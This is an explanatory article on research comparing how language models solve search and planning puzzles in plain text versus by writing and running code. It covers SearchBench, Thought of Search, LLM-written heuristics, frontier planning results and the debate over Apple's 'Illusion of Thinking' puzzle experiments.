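The 40 tasks come from two published collections, CLRS-30 and NP-Hard-Eval, and from a set that Tong and colleagues wrote. Most aren't puzzles, and in many of them the model has to carry out a textbook algorithm on given data. The six "NP-hard" tasks are the closest to search problems. Nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every large case of an NP-hard problem, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Running the program helped most on these six tasks.

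| Tasks | Problems | Text | Simulated | Executed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 NP-hard tasks | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| 16 tasks on tables, strings and graphs, with some sorting | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| 3 arithmetic tasks | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| 4 selection and string-matching tasks | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 1 binary search task | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
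| 10 other tasks, including scheduling and convex hulls | 106 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the bottom row seem more likely to come from a mismatch between the models' answers and the format the scoring expected than from a real failure on every task, though the paper doesn't explain them. These are standard exercises, and it is hard to believe that none of the six models wrote a working program for any of them. Leaving these tasks out would raise the executed score to about 54 percent and widen the gap slightly.

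The six models, all small or old by 2026 standards, were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral. They scored 13 to 23 percent in text and 42 to 53 percent with executed code. Doing well in text did not guarantee doing well with code, since Haiku scored highest of the six in text but second lowest with executed code.

The paper does not say whether extended reasoning was on, and long reasoning traces are the main reason recent models are good at text-only search. Most of the six models have no extended reasoning mode. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash do, but they scored only 23 and 21 percent in text, not far above the 17.5 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does not. They probably weren't reasoning at length, so the 17 percent is best read as a result for ordinary step-by-step answers.

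The prompts also restricted the models. Forbidding code in the text condition probably hurt their results little, since they did no better when they could write a program and simulate it. But because of this rule, the experiment doesn't show which method a model would choose. The executed condition had a more serious restriction, because the model wrote one program and never saw what it returned. About a fifth of the failed programs had a syntax error or crashed, and a model that reads the error message can often fix such mistakes. Another 70 percent ran normally but gave a wrong answer, which is harder to notice.

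Tong and colleagues ran a smaller check on two stronger models, using 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6 percent in text, 41.4 percent with simulation and 54.0 percent with execution. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7, 73.4 and 77.5 percent. The Opus figures are hard to interpret because they include 330 of its text answers but only 138 of its executed ones, apparently because the scoring software couldn't read the rest. If every missing answer counts as a failure, Opus scores higher in text (50 percent) than with execution (31 percent). The GPT-5.4 result is more reliable, because counting its missing answers as failures only lowers its executed score to 50 percent. Running the program then still beats text by 7 points, compared with 31 for the older models.

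### When the program is the weak point

SearchBench, a 2024 benchmark from Borazjanizadeh and colleagues, was run on older models but consists entirely of search problems. Its 1,107 problems cover 11 types, including jug puzzles, sliding tiles, magic squares and routes between cities, with about 100 of each. GPT-4 solved 1.4 percent of them in text and only 11.7 percent when it could write a program. o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, solved 18.6 percent in text and 38.2 percent with code.

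Code helped GPT-4 so little because only 19.1 percent of its programs returned an answer that even obeyed the puzzle's rules. A program must handle every state the search might reach, whereas a model reasoning in text can deal with one state at a time. SearchBench also alters the puzzles' rules, so GPT-4 could not reuse a program it had seen in training.

The researchers then gave GPT-4 four worked examples of A* programs, each written for a different kind of problem. This added about 5 points. A two-stage version did much better:

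1. GPT-4 wrote a general A* function for a type of problem. Software checked that the code ran, that it returned a list, and that the list held the right kind of data. If any check failed, GPT-4 tried again.
2. GPT-4 wrote a short function that filled in the details of each instance, such as the start and the goal.

With this procedure GPT-4 solved 57.1 percent of the problems, and half of those solutions were also optimal. The checks only caught programs that crashed, ran too long or returned the wrong kind of output; they didn't test whether an answer was correct. Together, these simple checks and the split into two stages raised the score by roughly 40 points, which suggests that many of GPT-4's earlier failures were ordinary programming failures. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of retrying from the effect of splitting the task.

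Borazjanizadeh and colleagues also examined 50 A* programs that had returned suboptimal answers. The search itself was mostly sound. In path-finding problems, 87 percent of the programs generated new states correctly, but only 13 percent recorded the path correctly, often because they left out the starting point. In the sliding-tile puzzles, every program generated new states correctly, but only 20 percent described the goal correctly. The puzzles had unusual goals, and GPT-4 may have used the familiar one instead, in which case even a program that ran perfectly would solve the wrong puzzle. Because the researchers picked programs that had failed, these percentages understate how well GPT-4 did overall, but they show where it went wrong.

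### Asking the model only for the rules

One way to avoid such mistakes is to have the model write less of the code. *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4 for only two functions, the successor function and the goal test, and plugged them into a standard breadth-first or depth-first search. For the jug puzzle, GPT-4 would write only `next_states` and the line that checks for a 4.

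The researchers ran the whole process five times on each of four sets of problems, including the Game of 24 and PrOntoQA, a collection of logic questions in which the solver applies if-then rules to known facts. Every pair of functions solved every solvable problem in its set.

| Problem set | Problems | Average exchanges with GPT-4 | Time to solve the whole set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 1,362 | 2.2 | 1.9 to 6.8 seconds |
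| Mini crosswords | 20 | 3.8 | 5.5 to 346 seconds |
| Block World | 502 | 3.8 | 0.6 to 9.7 seconds |
| PrOntoQA | 4,000 | 2.6 | 2.2 to 2.5 seconds |

By comparison, *Tree of Thoughts* called GPT-4 about 100 times per game in the Game of 24 and still failed on about a quarter of the games. A single call took about 7 seconds, longer than the program needed for all 1,362 games. For Block World, Katz and colleagues estimate that calling GPT-4 for every state the search visits would take about 14 days and cost over $1,000, with no guarantee that the answers would be right.

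Their program uses breadth-first search, which is guaranteed to be sound (it returns only valid solutions) and complete (it always finds a solution when one exists), provided that the successor function and the goal test are correct. The goal test printed in the paper for the Game of 24 can fail because it checks whether the last remaining number equals exactly 24. The only way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8 / (3 − 8/3), which Python's ordinary division evaluates to slightly less than 24 because of rounding. A search with this goal test would wrongly report that the hand has no solution.

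The perfect scores also depended on human help. A person who understood each problem read the code and told GPT-4 what was wrong with it, whereas GPT-4 had no such help in SearchBench. In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues tried to remove the need for this person. The problems were also small: no Game of 24 has more than 4,573 states, and the Block World puzzles had only four or five blocks. For the crosswords, the researchers supplied ten possible answers to each clue, including the right one, while *Tree of Thoughts* had to come up with the words itself. Despite these limits, the main finding is still that GPT-4, which usually failed to write a whole search program, could describe the rules of a puzzle correctly after two to four exchanges.

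### Asking the model for an estimate of distance

Puzzles too big for breadth-first search require a heuristic as well as correct rules. A heuristic, like the h in A*, estimates how far a state is from the goal. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had a language model write heuristics as Python functions. The model wrote several candidates for each planning domain (a family of problems with the same rules), and the researchers kept the one that worked best on training problems.

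The planner used greedy best-first search, which always goes next to the state with the smallest heuristic value h and ignores how many moves it took to get there. It generates every state from the formal rules, so a poor heuristic can't produce an illegal plan, though it can slow the search or stop it from finishing in time. Asking a model for a heuristic is therefore safer than asking it for a successor function, where a mistake can make the answer wrong.

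The chosen heuristics solved far more unseen problems than the best general-purpose ones and about as many as the strongest methods that learn from examples. They ran in a plain Python planner, while the competing planners used heavily optimised C++. In some domains the search also examined fewer states than the competing planners, so the models' heuristics sometimes gave better estimates as well as being quick to compute.

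*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) compared model-written heuristics with model-written policies, which are programs that choose the next move directly from the current state. Policies were faster on simple problems, but search with a heuristic solved more of the complex ones. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman, 2026) applied model-written heuristics to problems that are awkward to express in PDDL, such as those with complicated numerical constraints. It reports results that often match or beat those of the best existing planners.

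### Frontier models planning in text

In March 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp opened their paper on heuristics by stating that language models fail to plan reliably. Earlier results on PlanBench, a widely used planning test, support this. The Decoder reported in 2024 that OpenAI's o1, reasoning in text, solved 97.8 percent of the test's Block World problems but 52.8 percent of a version that disguised the names of things. Even the 97.8 percent was on easy problems, which have at most five blocks and need no more than 16 moves.

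Later in 2025 the same three researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since updated with newer models. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some of the Block World problems have hundreds of blocks and need more than 1,000 moves. As in the Apple researchers' puzzle experiments, the models had no tools. Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL and had one attempt. A validator checked every plan. Three conventional planners attempted the same problems, with 30 minutes for each.

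To test how much the models relied on familiar words, the researchers also replaced every name with a random string, a change that does not affect a planner.

| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
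| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

This is the strongest evidence that models can solve hard search problems in text. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's main tracks, and its score stayed close to Scorpion Maidu's when the names were random. Memory may have helped a little, because Gemini's reasoning traces show that it often recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure. But in the other four, which it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than it had with normal names.

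It is less clear whether the models were searching. Gemini's lead over the planner Scorpion Maidu comes entirely from two domains, Childsnack and Spanner. Childsnack involves making and serving sandwiches to children, some of whom have allergies, and Spanner involves collecting spanners and using them to tighten nuts at a gate. Gemini solved 89 of these 90 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. On the other six domains together, Gemini solved 156 and Scorpion Maidu solved 181. Plans in both Childsnack and Spanner repeat the same few actions many times, so a model that spots the pattern hardly has to search. In Spanner, for example, it can pick up every spanner and then walk to the gate. Simple rules like this are much less useful in Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Gemini solved 15 Sokoban problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

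The traces support this. In Block World, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which takes more moves than necessary but avoids any search. A rule like this doesn't shorten the plan, though. In Miconic, a lift has to take passengers to their floors, and delivering them one at a time always works. All three planners solved all 45 problems, while Gemini solved 36. LAMA's Miconic plans have up to 1,438 steps, so Gemini probably lost track in the longer ones. However, GPT-5 wrote a valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps.

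The planners still need far fewer computing resources. They typically finish within seconds on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single problem. The test accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding a shortest one.

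People wrote these planners, so the study doesn't measure what Gemini 3.1 Pro would gain from writing and running its own code. The scores suggest that Gemini would gain from using a planner. Using the better of Gemini and Scorpion Maidu in each domain would solve 279 of the 360 problems, 34 more than Gemini solved alone.

### How far the gap has narrowed

On problems of a fixed size, the gap between text and executed code has narrowed a good deal. On SearchBench, GPT-4 solved eight times as many problems with code as in text, and o1-preview solved twice as many. The gap in percentage points grew from 10 to 20, however, because o1-preview was also better at writing programs. In Tong and colleagues' experiments, the advantage of running the program fell from 31 points for the six older models to between 7 and 11 for GPT-5.4. Nearly all of that change came from better reasoning in text. With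 executed code, GPT-5.4 scored about the same as Codestral, a much weaker model, although the two answered different samples of problems.

These comparisons are rough, and none of the experiments tests a leading 2026 model on the same puzzles both ways, with long reasoning allowed in text and repeated attempts allowed in code. Such a test would probably show little or no gap on easy puzzles and a large one on big puzzles, because a program can visit thousands of states a second. The gap should last longest on exhaustive searches. In *GraphNIAH*, GPT-5.6-Luna got every question wrong when it had to count the vertices reachable from a given one, but a few lines of breadth-first search would count them exactly.

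## The dispute over Apple's puzzle experiments

In the best-known test of language models on search problems, the models could not run code. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), released by a group at Apple in June 2025, reported that the reasoning models of the time solved small puzzles, struggled with larger ones, and solved none beyond a certain size. The group took this as a sign of fundamental limits on what such models can do by reasoning. Critics replied within days that the experiment had measured something else, such as how long an answer a model will write. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and a revised version answers the main objections.

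The researchers used four puzzles that they could make bigger one piece at a time. Two of them, Tower of Hanoi and Block World, appeared earlier. In Checker Jumping, red checkers on the left of a row must swap places with blue checkers on the right by sliding forward into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

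| Puzzle | What sets the size | Shortest solution | Where accuracy fell to about zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | n disks | 2^n − 1 moves | 8 or 9 disks |
| Checker Jumping | n checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | n pairs | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Block World | n blocks | Grows roughly in line with n | About 30 blocks |

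Most of the tests compared a reasoning model with an ordinary model built on the same base. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A validator replayed every list of moves, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Solutions didn't have to be the shortest possible.

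### Three ranges of difficulty

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both scored zero, even when the researchers gave them equal computation and counted the best of many attempts.

The models' reasoning traces got longer as the puzzles grew, but began to shorten near the size where accuracy collapsed, even though the models were mostly well below their token limits. This effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

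Shojaee and colleagues also extracted every complete solution that Claude proposed in its traces and checked each one. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then considered wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it proposed wrong solutions before correct ones. With eight or more disks, almost none of the solutions anywhere in the traces were correct. The paper includes a trace for the two-disk puzzle, which takes three moves. Claude solves it immediately and then repeats the same solution at least six times. Some of this rechecking happens because Claude treats the description of the goal as missing a number and keeps returning to what the line might mean.

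Critics and supporters most often cite an experiment in which the researchers put the recursive method for Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so the model only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks as it had without the method.

### Whether the models ran out of room

Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, is a short comment that Anthropic's Claude Opus largely wrote. Its first objection to Apple's experiments is that a model can't write a solution longer than its output limit. The first version claimed that the Tower of Hanoi runs "systematically exceed" this limit, but the second says only that they "risk exceeding" it.

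The wording changed because the calculation did. The first version assumed that a model would write out its whole list of moves again at every step. At 10 tokens per move, that comes to about 5 × 4^n tokens for n disks, or 82,000 for seven disks, which would have put the limit almost exactly where accuracy fell. Readers pointed out that models don't work this way on large puzzles and instead go straight to the final list. The second version therefore counts the list once:

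| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10.5 million | About 164 times the limit |

The original experiment went up to 20 disks, so the objection holds for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those with more than 12. But an answer for eight disks takes only a twenty-fifth of the limit. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, count 8 tokens per move and also find that the list stops fitting at 13 disks. They state that this matches the reported failures, but those began at eight. They add that a reasoning trace can use another 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, but even that leaves nearly two-thirds of the limit unused at eight disks.

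Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes too early for the limit to explain it, but argues that the models choose to stop. A Twitter user posted a rerun in which a model broke off its list of moves with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". An automatic validator would count this as a reasoning failure. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the answers go wrong long before the end. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255, and with ten disks around move 100 out of 1,023.

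Both can be right, because a model that estimates a puzzle is too long to work through may skip the working, list moves without tracking the disks, and soon make an illegal move. That would explain why traces get shorter at the same puzzle size where accuracy collapses. Khan and colleagues compare this to a person who sees that a task is hopeless and stops trying, but they don't test the idea.

The size of the drop also suggests that the models changed how they worked. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes Claude's accuracy as just under 80 percent with seven disks and practically zero with eight. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so if Claude had kept the same accuracy per move, it would have solved about 64 percent of the eight-disk puzzles. A constant error rate per move, which Khan and colleagues propose as another explanation,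 therefore can't account for the drop. Claude must have become much less accurate per move. The failures with twelve disks, some of which came before move 50, also suggest this.

Shojaee and colleagues tested a related objection, that the models fail because they pick each token partly at random. When they had R1 always choose its most likely token, it failed at eight disks. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2 percent of eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine. So random choice isn't the cause, although a model can also make the same mistake every time.

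The 18.2 percent score can't come from 25 samples, because each would be worth 4 percentage points, but 4 successes out of 22 would give it. The researchers removed answers that didn't follow the requested format, which probably explains the missing samples. This matters for Lawsen's objection because the filter may determine whether an abbreviated answer is marked wrong or excluded.

### Giving the models more room

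If models failed because the answers were too long, they should do better when they can write the answer in parts. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, with each new request starting from the position Gemini had reached. They ran each puzzle ten times. Gemini still failed consistently on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with about eight or more disks. Once the puzzle was too hard, its answers to the individual requests also became shorter, even though each request asked for only a few moves.

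This is the best evidence against the idea that models fail only because the answer is long. It isn't conclusive, because one bad request still makes a run fail, and because resuming from a half-finished tower may be harder for a model than continuing its own list, since it has to work out from the position alone which part of the recursive method comes next. The researchers also had two copies of Gemini take turns, and they had trouble with only four disks. In most runs, the two copies made legal moves back and forth without getting any closer to the goal.

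Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, gave four models a scratchpad that let them spread an answer over up to five rounds and carry notes between rounds. Across six sizes of Tower of Hanoi, the models solved 38 of 120 puzzles with the scratchpad and 39 of 120 without it. In the twenty-disk run that succeeded without a mistake, the software also requested one move at a time, but it took a vote on every move. Removing errors helped in that run, whereas extra room to write did very little by itself in these two experiments.

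### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's other main objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable, is correct. The Apple researchers used a two-seat boat for up to three pairs and a three-seat boat for more. Under the puzzle's rules, a three-seat boat can't bring six or more pairs across, so every model was bound to fail those puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues state that two seats are enough for at most three pairs, three seats for at most five, and four seats for any number.

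Lawsen also writes that models received zero for correctly recognising that a puzzle was impossible, but the comment gives no example of a model doing so. Even an answer of "impossible" would be weak evidence that a model had recognised this. When Khan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini solvable River Crossing puzzles without tools, it sometimes declared them "logically impossible" after a long and faulty reasoning trace.

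In their revised version, Shojaee and colleagues keep only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They explain that larger puzzles need a four-seat boat, which changes the puzzle's structure and makes it less suitable, but they don't say outright that the original cases had no solution. The puzzle description in the NeurIPS version of their paper still assigns a three-seat boat to every size above three pairs and gives no upper limit.

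They also reply, fairly, that the impossible cases make no difference to the main result, since the models already failed at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 crossings. But one printed trace shows Claude failing with only two pairs, which is hard to explain by length or impossibility. Claude considers sending one pair across and bringing the agent back, which is how a correct solution starts. It rejects this on the grounds that an actor is left with the wrong agent, although the actor's own agent is also there. Later it makes the same two moves, adds a third that does break the rule, and labels the solution correct. The prompt had included a working solution for two pairs as an example of the answer format.

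The researchers suggest that models do badly at River Crossing because larger versions are rare on the web. That is doubtful for three pairs with a two-seat boat, which is the old "jealous husbands" puzzle under new names. Its solution is easy to find in books and online, though the new names may have kept the models from recognising the puzzle.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on only the solvable cases of the same puzzle. It easily solved every case with a two-seat boat, including the one with three pairs, and reliably solved cases with up to 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. The failure at three pairs was therefore a weakness of particular models in early 2025, not of reasoning models in general.

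The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds because the puzzle requires no search. With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Each actor stays with their own agent, so no crossing can break the puzzle's rule. Gemini did worst with five pairs and three seats. That puzzle takes only 11 crossings, but few sequences work and there is no simple pattern to repeat. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compare it to the narrow region between easy and impossible cases where ordinary search algorithms also struggle. They also describe three-seat puzzles with more than five pairs as having more solutions, although by their own rule for solvability these have none.

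Lawsen similarly argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard the other puzzles are. In Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines the next move, while in Block World a solver has many possible moves to choose from. Shojaee and colleagues partly agree, and say they use size mainly to track a model within one puzzle. Lawsen also points out that the Block World prompt asked for the minimum number of moves, which is much harder than finding any solution, although the validator accepted any valid list of moves. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum", but still describes the aim as using the fewest moves.

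### Knowing the method and carrying it out

To show that the models understood Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen asked them to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says there were too few trials for a proper statistical test.

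Asking models to write a program that solves Tower of Hanoi doesn't test search. The recursive program is a few lines long and appears in many programming courses, so a model can write it from memory. The program doesn't search either, because it never compares alternatives or reaches a dead end. Adding disks doesn't make it harder to write, since the same lines work for 3 disks and for 15. The result does show that the models had the method available in a form a computer could run.

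The Apple researchers had reached much the same conclusion by giving the models the algorithm. This didn't help, so not knowing the method probably wasn't the problem. Their result and Lawsen's function both suggest that the models knew how to solve Tower of Hanoi but failed to carry out the solution in text. The two sides disagree about whether this is a failure of reasoning. Lawsen thinks the models can reason and the test measured "typing", while Shojaee and colleagues consider following a procedure reliably to be part of reasoning.

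Critics also argued that supplying the method made no difference only because every model had already memorized the solution to Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with the less familiar Checker Jumping and again saw no meaningful improvement. But the Tower of Hanoi prompt gives a procedure in which every step leads towards the goal, while the Checker Jumping prompt gives a depth-first search, so a model that follows it has to carry out the entire search in text. Shojaee and colleagues argue that following an algorithm should take much less work than finding a solution, but a model following this algorithm still has to find the solution. The second test is therefore weak evidence that models can't follow simple instructions. A better test would supply a rule that gives the next checker move directly, like the hints that helped models in the paper on reachability puzzles.

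### The same puzzles with a Python interpreter

Song and colleagues ran Apple's four puzzles again with and without tools. They tested two pairs of models, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with and without thinking. Each model attempted six sizes of every puzzle, from 3 to 13, five times each. They tried plain text, the scratchpad, a program that the model then had to step through itself, and a program that Python ran. Adding up the four models gives 120 attempts for each puzzle and method:

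| Puzzle | Text | Scratchpad | Simulated program | Executed program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | 39 | 38 | 39 | 120 |
| Block World | 31 | 47 | 45 | 78 |
| River Crossing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Checker Jumping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Tower of Hanoi row closely matches Tong and colleagues' results on their textbook tasks. Writing a program made no difference when the model had to work out the result itself, but running the program solved every puzzle. For Block World, the simulated program and the scratchpad both helped somewhat.

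The totals hide large differences between the models:

| Executed programs, out of 30 | V3 | R1 | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3 Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Block World | 6 | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| River Crossing | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Checker Jumping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reasoning models wrote much better programs for Block World than the ordinary models did, and only R1 wrote any that worked for River Crossing. V3 solved slightly fewer Block World puzzles with code (6) than in text (7).

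These numbers are based on less evidence than they seem to be. With code, each model's score on a given puzzle was the same at all six sizes. V3, for example, solved one Block World puzzle out of five at every size tested, from 3 to 13. The likely reason is that each run produced one general program, which worked either at all sizes or at none. If so, the 30 attempts amount to five programs per model and puzzle, and one more working program would add six successes to a score.

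The River Crossing scores have a more serious problem. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, which makes every puzzle with seven or more pairs unsolvable, yet they report that R1 solved four out of five at 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs. Either they used a larger boat than they describe or their validator accepted illegal crossings. If the validator was at fault, the scores for three and five pairs are doubtful too.

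The zero scores for Checker Jumping are also doubtful. With three checkers of each colour, there are only 140 possible arrangements, which a short breadth-first search can check instantly. All four models could program Tower of Hanoi, so it would be strange if none of their 20 attempts included a working search. It seems at least as likely that the programs' output did not match the format the validator expected. Song and colleagues instead conclude that models still cannot solve some hard reasoning tasks, even with tools. Their design did not let the models see a program's output and make corrections.

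### Two models and a boat for twenty pairs

Khan and colleagues at Pfizer did let models see the results of their programs. They gave River Crossing puzzles and a Python interpreter to GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, and o4-mini, a reasoning model. With two to five pairs, both models typically wrote a correct breadth-first search and found a shortest solution. These puzzles included the one with five pairs and a three-seat boat, which o4-mini had failed to solve without tools and which gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the most trouble.

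With 20 pairs and a four-seat boat, GPT-4o failed and o4-mini succeeded. GPT-4o rejected a full search as impossible, generated a plausible rule for who should cross when, and used Python to print the resulting list of moves. The rule was wrong, but GPT-4o didn't detect the error, which Khan and colleagues found with their own validator. o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it wrote a simulation to test the plan. When the plan failed, o4-mini switched to a method that moves people in pairs, and it checked that method too before giving a correct answer.

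GPT-4o was right that a simple search would take too long. Recording which bank each of the 40 people and the boat is on gives 2^41 positions, or about two trillion. But the pairs are interchangeable, so a program only has to count how many are together on the left, together on the right, or split in either of two ways. That leaves 3,542 positions, before removing those that break the rules, and breadth-first search could handle them in well under a second. Neither model seems to have needed this search, since repeatedly taking two pairs over and bringing one back solves the puzzle in 37 crossings, and the hard part was noticing a good method or rejecting a bad one.

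Khan and colleagues see a general difference between models that only carry out a plan and models that can revise one. A handful of shared ChatGPT conversations can't establish that, since GPT-4o might have found the shuttle immediately on another attempt. The conversations do show that GPT-4o used Python to write out an answer it had already settled on, while o4-mini used it to check whether its plan worked.

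### What a failure without tools counts for

Marcus thinks Apple's results severely weaken the hope that language models will lead to general intelligence. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise well to cases similar to their training data and badly beyond it, and he sees the models' collapse on the puzzles as another example. He points out that Herbert Simon solved Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957 and that first-year students solve it with a short program. He also quotes Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple researchers, who says they are arguing that the models' process doesn't look logical, because the models fail even when given the algorithm, and not that people have no limits.

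Marcus takes seriously the objection that many people would also fail with eight disks. He replies that we built computers because people make such mistakes, so a system presented as generally intelligent should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability. He also warns that users may see a model pass a test with four disks and wrongly conclude that it has a general solution. Apple's data support this warning well, since accuracy in text fell from high to almost zero with the addition of one or two disks.

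Marcus's standard nevertheless seems to favour giving models an interpreter, because that is the obvious way to combine flexibility with reliability. He accepts that models can write Python to make up for their weaknesses, but says even this is unreliable. For the models Song and colleagues tested, his claim of unreliability was wrong for Tower of Hanoi but right for River Crossing, where three of the four never wrote a working program.

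Apple's critics think the experiment shows only a limit on how many moves a model can write out in text, not a limit on reasoning in general. They argue that a sensible person who had to list 1,023 moves would write a script. Khan and colleagues make the point most strongly, saying the models were forced to act as human simulators. On this view, a model that explains the method and programs it correctly has shown most of what matters about its understanding, even if it then makes mistakes in the list.

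That argument works well for Tower of Hanoi, where the method is well known but takes many moves to carry out. It works less well for River Crossing, where Claude rejected a legal crossing and accepted an illegal one in a puzzle of only five moves. A puzzle that short isn't tedious to work through, and Claude could easily write the same confusion about the rules into a program.

Shojaee and colleagues left tools out on purpose. They compare their test to an exam in which students have to integrate by hand, even though software could do it, so that the teacher can see whether they understand the method. That is a good reason to exclude tools. They also question whether a model that can't carry out steps reliably could write complex code, and here the evidence is against them. R1 solved no Tower of Hanoi puzzle with nine or more disks in text, but every program it wrote for those puzzles worked.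 A model can therefore be good at writing a procedure and poor at carrying it out.

All of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so the puzzle sizes at which those models failed are a poor guide to what newer models can do. The lift plan that GPT-5 wrote without tools already has more moves than the solution to the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, though it solves a different puzzle. However, GPT-5.6-Luna and Qwen3.5 still tended to stop early in *GraphNIAH*.

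## What models do when they may choose

Most of the experiments so far either prohibited code or required it. Users of chatbots and coding agents usually do neither, so the model must decide whether to write a program. It may reason in text about a puzzle that a short program would solve, or write a program for a question it could have answered correctly without one. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) calls the second mistake tool overuse.

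Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) conducted the first systematic study of this choice in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o1-preview, on 14 tasks that a program could in principle solve. The tasks ranged from arithmetic and logic questions to Block World and the Game of 24. Three models could use OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which runs Python that the model writes and returns the output to it. On two tasks, the researchers made the problems steadily harder and recorded when these three models used code.

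### When GPT-4o stayed with text

GPT-4o multiplied small numbers in text and very large numbers with code, and got both right. It made mistakes on numbers in between, which were too large for it to multiply reliably in text but not large enough for it to use code. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, both weaker models, used code for anything slightly difficult and made no mistakes at any size.

In the Game of 24, GPT-4o answered every puzzle in text, even when the researchers gave it more numbers to combine. It solved 18 percent of the puzzles in the main test, while GPT-4o-mini, which usually wrote code, solved 62 percent. GPT-3.5 did even better in the runs that varied the difficulty.

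Chen and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. They argue that a larger model is better at reasoning in text, so it relies on text even where its reasoning isn't good enough. They infer this from the models' behavior, which may instead reflect differences in how OpenAI trained them. In another test, they had each model score its confidence in text and in code, then use the method with the higher score. This raised GPT-4o's result on the Game of 24 from 17 to 66 percent, so the model could apparently identify code as the better method when prompted to score both. But the same procedure lowered o1-preview's result from 78 to 63 percent.

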